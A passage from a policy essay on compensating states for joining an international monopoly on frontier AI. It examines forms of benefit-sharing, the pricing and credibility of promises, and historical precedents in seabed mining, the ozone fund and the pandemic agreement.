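Access means the use of finished systems. A company could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost 20 dollars a month worldwide, which was at least a fifth of the average monthly income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues doubt that AI companies will cut prices much for these countries, because some companies were reportedly losing money and customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. An international body could do so more easily, since its members could instruct it to charge less in poor countries such as Malawi.

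Money is the most flexible of the three, because a government can spend it on roads if it needs roads more than AI. The best-known scheme is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's output. The promise costs a company little while profits that large are hypothetical. OpenAI started its commercial arm with a similar rule, which capped investors' returns and sent anything above the cap to a non-profit. It dropped the cap in October 2025, when such profits had begun to look realistic, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead.

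### Five difficulties

Dennis and colleagues identify five problems that affect all three forms:

- Benefit-sharing may be redundant, because markets may spread AI anyway. Prices have fallen quickly, and people in most countries can download good models for nothing.
- It may be intractable, because it asks governments and companies to do expensive things for foreigners. In 2023 only 5 of 31 rich countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.
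- It may increase risks, by helping people to misuse AI or by adding competitors to a race.
- Other geopolitical goals may get in the way. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, stress how much the rivalry between the United States and China affects who gets what. Governments will be least willing to share AI when it matters most for their power.
- Powerful states may use it for coercion.

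A monopoly would largely remove the worry about redundancy, since there would be no market in frontier AI to spread the benefits, but it would make coercion a bigger worry. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways coercion could happen. A frontier state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. The MAGIC plan comes uncomfortably close to this because it rules out selling chips to outsiders. Or the sharing could begin on good terms, and the supplier could threaten to end it once hospitals and ministries had come to rely on it. The dependent state may then be worse off than if nobody had offered it anything, because it will have planned around the promise.

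A later Oxford proposal, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025), defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Combining benefits with limits suits a treaty, since a state would accept both together. But somebody has to decide which capabilities are dangerous, and a frontier state might be tempted to include the most profitable ones.

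Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, from a related workshop, suggests a more concrete mechanism. Public infrastructure for AI would make datasets, models and the interfaces for using them widely available. It would be modelled on India's Unified Payments Interface, which lets people with accounts at different banks pay each other by phone. However, India built its payment system itself and controls it, while members of a monopoly would not have built their frontier models themselves and would not control them.

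### Matching payments to objections

States object to a monopoly for different reasons, and each form of sharing answers only some of them.

| Objection | Development resources | Access to systems | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| We would lose income and growth | Helps slowly, if there are engineers to use them | Helps where people have electricity and internet | Answers it, if the sum is large enough |
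| Our hospitals and firms need frontier AI | Helps only if local models are good enough | Answers it, while access lasts | Helps only if the body will sell |
| We would depend on a foreign supplier | Answers it, but at frontier scale undoes the monopoly | Leaves it, and may make it worse | Leaves it |
| Our languages and values would suffer | Answers much of it, even on a modest scale | Helps if members may adapt the models | Pays for recordings and local projects |
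| We would have no say | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| A rival could attack or coerce us | Answers part of it, but undoes the monopoly | Provides defences that the supplier can withdraw | Leaves it, apart from buying other weapons |

Of the three kinds of benefit, only development resources could make a state independent at the frontier, but a state with enough of them could also build the frontier AI it had agreed not to develop. A treaty can safely share smaller amounts, which would do a lot to support languages such as Yoruba or Māori but would help Indian defence planners very little.

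Money is the easiest benefit to share, but it leaves the most objections unanswered. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the paper by Dennis and colleagues, accepts in its summary of the paper that money may not address concerns about self-determination. None of the three forms of benefit-sharing gives a state a say in governance. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on why the American government might share benefits for strategic reasons, distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, though it acknowledges that the line is fuzzy. Dennis and colleagues suggest "sharing governance" as an additional form. This may well be worth more to middle powers than the other three.

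A simple model shows why money does little for security. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), several firms race to build a transformative system, and each decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The model includes a number called enmity, *e*, for how much a firm minds losing. If *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it is as good as winning. When *n* firms are equally likely to win, each can expect

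payoff = *S*/*n* + (1 − *e*) × *S* × (*n* − 1)/*n*

where *S* is the chance of avoiding disaster. With five firms and an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, the payoff is 0.16 if enmity is 1 and 0.48 if enmity is 0.5. A share of the winner's profits should reduce enmity in a firm that mainly minds missing out on the money. It probably does much less for a government that expects the winner to dominate it.

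### The price of the right

Even where money is the right kind of payment, somebody has to decide how much. For a state that could plausibly build its own systems, a rough price is:

price = (expected value of building − cost + insurance value) ÷ chance that the promise is kept

Take an invented middle power that is considering a national AI project:

- The project has a 50 per cent chance of producing a good system, which would be worth 20 billion dollars, so its expected value is 10 billion.
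- It costs 8 billion, whether or not it works.
- There is a 20 per cent chance that foreign suppliers will cut the country off. A system of its own would then save it 30 billion, but it has only a 50 per cent chance of having one. The insurance is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 billion, or 3 billion.

The right is worth 10 − 8 + 3, or 5 billion dollars. (Waiting to see whether building gets cheaper has an option value too, which would raise the figure.) If the government were certain of being paid, it should accept anything above 5 billion. If it has doubts, it needs a larger promise to make up for them:

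| Chance that the promise is kept | Promise needed (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5 |
| 80% | 6.25 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 25% | 20 |
| 10% | 50 |

At 10 per cent, buying out a dozen such countries would take promises of 600 billion dollars, nearly three times what rich countries gave in official aid in 2024.

In practice the problem is worse, because a larger promise is also more tempting to break. Suppose the chance of payment starts at 60 per cent for a token sum and falls by 2 percentage points for every billion promised. A promise of 10 billion then has a 40 per cent chance of being kept and is worth 4 billion. A promise of 15 billion is worth 4.5 billion, and one of 20 billion is worth only 4 billion. This government would sign for 5 billion in cash, but no promise of payment would persuade it, because none is worth more than 4.5 billion.

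The treaty also makes the country safer, because its rivals stop building frontier AI too. If the added safety is worth 2 billion dollars, the government needs only 3 billion in compensation rather than 5 billion, and if it is worth more than 5 billion, the government should sign without compensation. Rivals might break their promises too. But convincing a government that frontier AI is dangerous may cost much less than paying it to sign, and compensation matters most for governments that doubt the danger.

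The formula treats a cut-off as a loss of money. A government that thinks a cut-off could make it lose a war would value the insurance far more, perhaps at more than anyone could pay.

### Why the promise is hard to trust

Before a monopoly on frontier AI exists, its founders have reason to offer other states generous terms, because a state that refuses could build frontier AI or help somebody else do so. That reason disappears once members have handed over their chips and their engineers have found other work. The monopoly could then cut the payments in half, and members could do little about it. States can foresee this before they sign, so even sincere founders will have trouble persuading them.

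The economist Raymond Vernon called a similar problem in mining the obsolescing bargain. A company can insist on good terms before it digs a mine, because it can still take its money elsewhere. Afterwards the host government can change the terms. Chile nationalised its large American-owned copper mines in 1971 and deducted so much in past profits from the compensation that the main owners were due nothing. Members of an AI monopoly would be in the position of the mining companies, but with no home government powerful enough to take up their case.

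The founders might still pay. They may want a good reputation for other negotiations, and officials often keep promises out of habit or decency. They may also fear that resentful members will hide chips and resume AI development. But these motives are weakest when keeping the promise is expensive, for example during a recession or a war.

### A deal that enforces itself

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, uses a mathematical model to examine when a leading state can persuade a trailing one to leave the race to transformative AI. The race ends when a state makes this breakthrough. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs money, sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Neither state knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take.

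Under one possible benefit-sharing deal, the trailing state stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, the leader gives it an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. The trailing state gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, the leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough first, and both have fewer accidents.

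Whether the deal holds can depend on how far one state is behind the other. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather keep everything, because the leader has little to fear. If it is two behind, both states keep the deal. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. They find it when the breakthrough matters a great deal and ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable. If ordinary advances are worth little, a state that is far enough behind may give up racing without any payment.

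They also tried cash in place of technology. A single payment fails unless some authority can enforce the contract, since the trailing state can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments can fail too:

1. The trailing state has stopped research and receives only cash, so the gap grows.
2. At some point the gap is so wide that the trailing state would not bother to race, and the leader has no reason to go on paying.
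3. The trailing state sees this coming and plans to resume research just before that point.
4. The leader expects that, so it stops paying earlier still.
5. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, and the two never make a deal.

Sharing technology keeps the trailing state from falling further behind, so that state can always threaten to race again. Cash works under some conditions, including a few where sharing technology doesn't, but it tends to fail when discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is far off, as is fairly plausible for AI.

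The model's assumptions are strong. It has only two states, neither can attack or sabotage the other, and each knows what the other stands to gain. In the basic version, each also sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this for one side at a time and find that a deal is sometimes still possible despite secret research or hidden discoveries. A negotiation among 190 governments would be much more complicated, and the model can't show how likely its conditions are to hold.

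The amount of sharing also has to be right. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a trailing state with limited abilities holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Dennis and colleagues cite it to warn that sharing could bring a state close enough to the leader to tempt it into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

The model shows that rivals can cooperate, but it gives reason to doubt that a deal would hold under a monopoly. The leader keeps its word because the other state can restart its programme, and a strict monopoly would remove that ability. In the model the leader also keeps its own programme and eventually wins, so the deal is much closer to a non-proliferation club. It also offers little to the poorest countries. France might be near enough to the frontier for somebody to pay it to stop, but Laos is so far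 behind that nobody needs to.

### Making the promise firmer

Founders could try to make up for the lost threat in several ways, and each of them covers only part of the problem.

The states offering compensation could pay in advance, or at least in step with disarmament. Ukraine was compensated in step for giving up its nuclear warheads. Under an agreement of January 1994, it was to send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, while Russia sent reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Russia delivered the fuel but later broke its open-ended promise to respect Ukraine's borders. An AI treaty could exchange chips for money in the same way. However, states could not pay out a share of 2045 profits in advance, because nobody knows how large those profits will be.

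With escrow, a third party holds the payment until both sides have done their part. In January 1981 Iran released 52 American hostages after Algeria confirmed that nearly 8 billion dollars of Iranian assets had reached an escrow account at the Bank of England. The arrangement worked even though the two governments did not trust each other. But the safety of an account that has to last for decades depends on the country that holds it. In 2022 Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of Russia's reserves, so a government that expects a dispute with them has reason to doubt that its money would be safe there. A neutral state could also keep copies of the body's models and release them if the body cut a member off. Those copies would quickly become outdated, and storing them would create another place from which the models could be stolen.

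Equity would give members a share of ownership. Dennis and colleagues describe an AI Growth Bond, under which a public body buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends internationally. Its income would rise with the value of AI and would not depend on a parliament approving aid every year. However, a monopoly run for safety might never make a profit, and owning part of a company doesn't guarantee access to its product, as Iran found with its stake in a French-led uranium enrichment company.

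Votes are better suited to the problem because they can keep the body dependent on its members' consent. The treaty could require a majority of the states without frontier AI to approve each budget or each large training run. A body that stopped paying would then lose its funding. Such votes would restrain officials and a bloc that respects the rules, but they would not stop a host government willing to seize the laboratory.

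The firmest guarantee is hardware on a member's own territory. Chips that can run copies of the body's models would protect Kenya from a sudden cut-off, though not from losing future improvements. If Kenya's chips can also train models, it can threaten to resume development, as in Stafford and Trager's deal, and the monopoly is then only as secure as the locks on those chips. Engineers might be able to build chips that unlock for training only if the body breaks its promises, but someone would have to judge whether it had, and a mistake could restart the race.

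Trade might also provide some of the compensation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the incentives that researchers have proposed for joining an AI treaty, including a plan under which certified states would restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified states. It also cites a finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and have means of enforcement. Trade is easier to rely on than a gift because a seller who profits has a reason to keep selling, although members of a monopoly would still have only one seller.

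A sensible government would probably ask for several of these at once, and would heavily discount any benefit it had not received in full before giving up its right to develop frontier AI.

### Whether self-government is for sale

Some objectors would refuse even a guaranteed payment because they think a state cannot sell self-government. They argue that people value governing themselves, not only the benefits it brings, so greater wealth doesn't fully compensate a country that others run. A government also holds its powers on behalf of its citizens, including those not yet born, so it has no right to sell those powers. Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people can hand over power but never its sovereignty. A desperate state's consent may also mean little when the buyer is rich.

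The usual reply is that states trade away freedom of action in most treaties. Members of the World Trade Organization give up the freedom to set tariffs as they like, and in return other countries lower theirs. Hardly anybody thinks Brazil gave up its self-government by joining. If a state may accept limits on itself in exchange for limits on others, it seems odd to say that it may not accept them in exchange for money, which it can use for whatever its voters want.

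This reply works for limited powers that a state can take back, but less well for powers it surrenders permanently. A member can leave the World Trade Organization on six months' notice and then set its own tariffs. In 1903, by contrast, Panama granted the United States permanent control of the canal zone in return for $10 million and a yearly payment that began at $250,000. The United States paid, but Panamanians still resented the arrangement, and about twenty of them died in riots over it in 1964. They objected to a foreign power governing part of their country, which a larger payment would not have changed. Panama gained control of the canal at the end of 1999.

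Offering money can even make people less willing to agree. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in central Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste store near their village. About 51 per cent said yes. When they asked again, adding that the government would pay every resident, only about 25 per cent did. Many seem to have regarded accepting the store as a civic duty until the offer made it seem like a sale. Governments may be less put off by payment than villagers answering a survey. But a government willing to give up frontier AI for everyone's safety might find that decision harder to defend at home if its opponents could say it had been bought.

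So compensation can probably make up for lost income, and for a limit that is temporary or that a state can leave. It can't do much for a state that objects to permanently losing the right to decide. A treaty that lapses unless its members renew it would meet that objection better than a larger payment. The body would also have a reason to keep paying, as long as members were still able to refuse, because it would need their consent again in a few years.

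## How earlier promises of technology and money were kept

Developing countries have accepted limits on valuable activities before, in exchange for technology, money or medicine. The bargain over deep-seabed mining delivered very little, while the one over the ozone layer has paid out billions of dollars. A third, over pandemics, is unfinished.

### A mining company with two staff

Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the deep ocean floor, outside any country's waters. In the 1970s many people expected companies to start mining them soon, and developing countries feared that a few rich states would take them all. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared these minerals the common heritage of mankind. Under the convention, nobody may mine them without a contract from the International Seabed Authority, so every member gave up the freedom to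 mine on its own terms.

In return, the convention created the Enterprise, an international company that would mine for everyone's benefit. A private company that wanted a site had to survey enough seabed for two, and the Authority would reserve one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Members would finance the Enterprise's first mine. Companies would also have to license their mining technology to it, on fair commercial terms, if it couldn't buy equally good technology elsewhere. These demands came from the programme of economic reform that developing countries had persuaded the General Assembly to adopt in 1974.

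The United States had helped to design this bargain. Many developing countries wanted the Enterprise to be the only miner, so in 1976 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, offered the Enterprise finance and technology if they would let private companies mine too. Six years later President Reagan refused to sign. In a January 1982 statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he had demanded a treaty with no monopoly of the minerals for the Enterprise, no forced transfer of companies' technology, and no amendments that could bind the United States without the Senate's consent. The conference adopted the convention anyway, by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. In a July statement (Reagan Library, 1982), Reagan said that the states voting against or abstaining produced more than 60 per cent of the world's output.

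The objection about amendments was fair, because a later conference could have imposed new mining rules on members that disagreed. But Kissinger had offered the finance and technology, and a change of president was enough to end that offer.

By late 1993 sixty states had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force, but almost all of them were developing countries. Without rich members, the Authority would have had very little money, so the developing countries agreed to new terms in the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994).

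| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | Members owe it nothing, and it must start with joint ventures |
| Technology | Companies must license it if the Enterprise can't buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise buys it on the open market, and members promise to cooperate |
| Output | Limits protect mines on land | No such limits |
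| Amendments | A review conference could bind members that disagreed | That procedure no longer applies |
| Votes in the 36-member Council | Large majorities, or consensus on some subjects | A majority in any one of four groups can block a decision |

Three of the four voting groups have only four members each, so three countries can block a decision. The agreement also reserved a Council seat for the country with the largest economy when the convention came into force, which was the United States. Germany, Britain and Japan then joined. President Clinton signed the agreement too, but the Senate has never voted on it, so the United States stayed out even though developing countries had given up most of their compensation to bring it in.

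Thirty-two years later, the Enterprise consists of an interim director general and one research assistant, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026). It has no joint venture, though the director describes talks with one possible partner as very encouraging. Potential partners hesitate partly because the Authority hasn't finished its rules for commercial mining. It has worked on them since 2014 and will resume in March 2027, but members still disagree about how to share the proceeds, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Forty-five countries want a moratorium or a precautionary pause on seabed mining. Developing countries have received some training, which companies exploring the seabed must provide, but this is much less than a mining industry.

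Meanwhile, the United States is preparing to license deep-sea mining on its own. President Trump ordered faster permits in April 2025, and in January 2026 the government's ocean agency, NOAA, relying on a 1980 American law, let companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) explains that this unilateral approach undermines the International Seabed Authority's exclusive jurisdiction and arguably violates customary international law. The Authority's members unanimously defended its mandate in July, as IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules* (2026) reports.

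The Canadian firm The Metals Company applied through an American subsidiary the day after NOAA published the new rule. It wants about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor, roughly twice the area of Belgium. The company expects NOAA to decide by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). As of August, The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA’s Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026) listed certification and an environmental review among the remaining steps, so the December decision may not be the final one.

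Applications made outside the convention overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of seabed reserved for the Enterprise. The Authority has done little to deter such applications. In July it gave another subsidiary of the Metals Company a five-year extension on its exploration contract, while the company was asking the US government for many of the same areas.

Bad faith explains only part of this record. Reagan conceded in 1982 that the market didn't yet justify seabed mining, and no commercial mine has opened in international waters since. A share of the profits would have been worth nothing so far, even if every government had kept its word. Rich countries could still have supplied the finance and the technology without waiting for profits, although a mine opened in 1990 would probably have lost money.

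### Paying factories to change

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited CFCs and gave developing countries that used little of them an extra ten years to comply. China and India still refused to join. They had more than a third of the world's people, few of whom owned a refrigerator, and argued that countries which had already grown rich using CFCs should pay for the alternatives.

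Rich countries had a selfish reason to help pay for developing countries to give up CFCs, because hundreds of millions of new CFC refrigerators would have undone their own cuts. The parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund in London in June 1990. Its first three-year budget was 160 million dollars, rising to 240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also encouraged countries to join by restricting trade in CFCs with those that stayed out.

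The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing the same job without the banned chemical. Take an invented Indian company that makes shop freezers and uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year:

1. New equipment costs 1 million dollars, and training and trials cost 100,000.
2. The replacement refrigerant costs 100,000 dollars a year more, and the fund covers two years of that, so the total is 1.3 million. Any savings from the change would come off this.
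3. Foreigners own a fifth of the company, and the fund doesn't pay their share, which leaves 1.04 million.
4. That is 10.40 dollars for each kilogram of CFCs avoided. In the 1990s the fund's limit for commercial refrigeration was 15.21 dollars, so the project qualifies.

The fund also refused to pay for converting CFC factories built after July 1995, because otherwise a company could have built one just to be paid for converting it.

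An Executive Committee of seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries approves the projects. It normally decides by consensus, but if that fails, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set terms or award money on their own. UN agencies and the World Bank then run the projects. For large programmes, the committee pays in instalments that depend on verified results. In 1999 it agreed to pay China 150 million dollars over about ten years to close its CFC factories, and China closed nearly all of them in 2007, more than two years before the deadline.

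The Multilateral Fund's own page, *Pioneering environmental change*, gives a total of 4.5 billion dollars in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries. The grants can be quite small. Anwar's *Montreal protocol* (2016) reported that the fund approved 5.68 million dollars for the second phase of Pakistan's programme after five foam manufacturers had changed their methods. By 2010 developing countries had ended almost all production and use of CFCs and of halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. The fund now pays mainly to replace two later families of chemicals: HCFCs, which also damage ozone, and HFCs, which warm the climate. In 2025 it approved another 138 million dollars for 101 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025).

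The Montreal Protocol's promises were kept about as well as such promises ever are, but both sides had failures. Indian companies that wanted to make a patented replacement, HFC-134a, complained that foreign owners asked for as much as 25 million dollars for the technology, or for majority ownership of a joint venture. Money was easier to get than independence from foreign suppliers. After 2012, emissions of CFC-11, which is used to make insulating foam, rose again. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where someone was evidently making CFC-11 even though the protocol's fund had paid China to give it up. Emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down.

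The treaty also gave recipients an unusual protection. Under the 1990 amendments, developing countries' ability to comply depends on the promised money and technology. A country that has done what it can but hasn't received enough help may notify the other parties, which must then decide what to do. Until they meet, nobody can start proceedings against it for non-compliance.

### Samples now, vaccines later

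In the pandemic bargain, countries agree to share virus samples rather than to accept restraints. A country controls the samples of any dangerous new virus found on its territory, and laboratories abroad need those samples, or at least the virus's genetic sequence, to make vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. This led to a 2011 agreement on influenza, under which companies pay towards preparedness and promise WHO part of their vaccine production in a pandemic. There has been no flu pandemic since, so companies have not yet had to keep that promise.

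COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, fell short of a similar promise. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022. Rich countries had bought up much of the early supply, and India, whose factories COVAX was relying on, halted most exports in the spring of 2021 when its own epidemic worsened.

WHO's members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. But members left the system for sharing samples and products to an annex, and governments can't ratify the agreement until members agree on the annex, as Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo*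 (2026) explains.

They missed the first deadline, in May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with what the negotiators called significant progress but no final text. They plan three more rounds between January and March and aim to finish by May 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). The main disagreements are these:

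- **Access to the data.** Wealthy countries want a database that scientists everywhere can use easily. Some countries want one open only to users who register and sign contracts with WHO, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026).
- **How firm the return is.** Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute told KBIA that countries in the global south want "ironclad guarantees" of the resulting products. The annex also has to settle which manufacturers count as participants.
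- **Scope and oversight.** In September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases would take part, and to whom an advisory group would report. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes these talks for the Third World Network and found delegates calm and in no hurry.

Both sides of the dispute over sharing virus sequences have a reasonable case. Chinese scientists published the Covid-19 genome in January 2020 without asking for anything in return, and companies designed vaccines from it very quickly. A slow registration system could lead to more deaths in every country, including poor ones. But a government that uploads a sequence has nothing left to bargain with, and the vaccine it hopes for may be a year away and in great demand.

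The United States left WHO in January 2026 and is not taking part in the talks. American manufacturers could still sign contracts with WHO, though in an emergency their government could order them to supply Americans first. The agreement hasn't come into force, so while it shows how hard such terms are to agree on, it is too early to tell whether anyone will keep them.

### Five features compared

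Several features might explain why the ozone fund paid and the seabed regime mostly didn't. The last column shows what an international monopoly on frontier AI would probably have.

| Feature | Seabed | Ozone | Pandemics | AI monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap substitute for what states give up | Yes, metals from mines on land | Yes, for most uses | No, since a late vaccine is a poor substitute | Partly, if members can use the body's models |
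| Measurable costs | No, since the industry didn't exist | Yes, factory by factory | Partly, since doses can be counted but a sample is hard to price | Only for chips and data centres |
| Money before compliance | No | Largely, in instalments | No, samples come first | If the treaty requires it |
| Equal votes | Equal in the Assembly, but small groups can block the Council | Yes, half for each side | Equal in WHO's assembly, with the annex unsettled | Possible, but major powers would resist |
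| The strongest state joined | No | Yes, and paid the largest share | No, it has left WHO | Necessary, but it refuses now |
| Result | Very little delivered | Most of the money delivered | Not yet in force | |

The ozone fund has all five features, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The features are also connected. The United States probably joined because substitutes were on the way and its officials expected the benefits to far exceed the costs, and those same facts kept the bill small. If so, American membership was partly a result of the problem being easy, not an independent reason for the fund's success.

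A cheap substitute isn't enough to get such promises kept. The seabed regime had one in mines on land, which made seabed mining easy to give up but also left the Enterprise, the regime's own mining company, without a business. Equal votes don't seem to be enough either. Developing countries had a strong position in the original seabed institutions, and that was one of Reagan's reasons for staying out. The ozone committee, split equally between developed and developing countries, may have worked better because the split reassured donors as well.

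Measurable costs seem to have mattered more than United States membership in whether these promises were kept. A committee can check an invoice for freezer equipment, but not whether a country has received a fair share of mankind's common heritage. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology without a formula for how much help was due, and it delivered only modest amounts even with the United States as a member.

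The three cases suggest another explanation, that donors kept their promises when the recipients could take back what they had given. India and China could have gone on making CFCs, so donors had a continuing reason to pay. Developing countries had no seabed mining to use as a threat. Countries that find new viruses have leverage only until they share the sequence. This agrees with Stafford and Trager's model, in which a leading state keeps its side of the deal because the other can start racing again. But this explanation was chosen after the results were known, which makes it easy to fit to three cases.

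The three cases are most useful for suggesting terms a government could ask for. The ozone fund shows that rich countries sometimes pay for restraint, and the seabed regime shows that ratifying a treaty doesn't guarantee its promises will be kept. But three cases are too few to sensibly estimate the chance that an AI monopoly would pay, and they aren't a random sample, since people remember the ozone fund because it succeeded.

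### What an AI treaty could copy

Some of the ozone fund's rules would transfer fairly easily to the treaty, including payment in instalments. The treaty could also split the votes on the budget equally between the frontier states and all other states, and require a majority in each group.

The rule of paying incremental costs would be harder to adapt. If France closed a half-built data centre, an inspector could price the chips, the building and the cancelled contracts. Malawi has nothing to close, so it would receive almost nothing under the same rule for giving up the right to develop frontier AI. A committee also couldn't calculate what India might have earned from a model it never built, or what it would lose in a war without one. The treaty would need some other formula for those losses, such as a payment per inhabitant, and donors would have much more room to argue about the amount.

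All the grants the ozone fund has made total less than 1 per cent of the 500 billion dollars that Leicht thinks a serious joint AI project would cost. Rich countries have kept paying into the fund, but their payments come to about a hundred million dollars a year between them, which is weak evidence that they would keep paying a hundred times as much.

Access to the body's models could serve as the substitute, and it might work very well for a hospital. But a member of the monopoly would have only one supplier, whereas the freezer company could usually buy refrigerant from several.

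A monopoly could hardly exist unless the United States, the strongest state, joined, but it might not stay. The United States offered the Enterprise money and technology in 1976 and rejected the deal in 1982, and it left WHO after helping to found it. A treaty could at least copy the Montreal Protocol clause that ties developing countries' compliance to the help they receive, though the clause would be much less useful to a member that had already handed over its chips.
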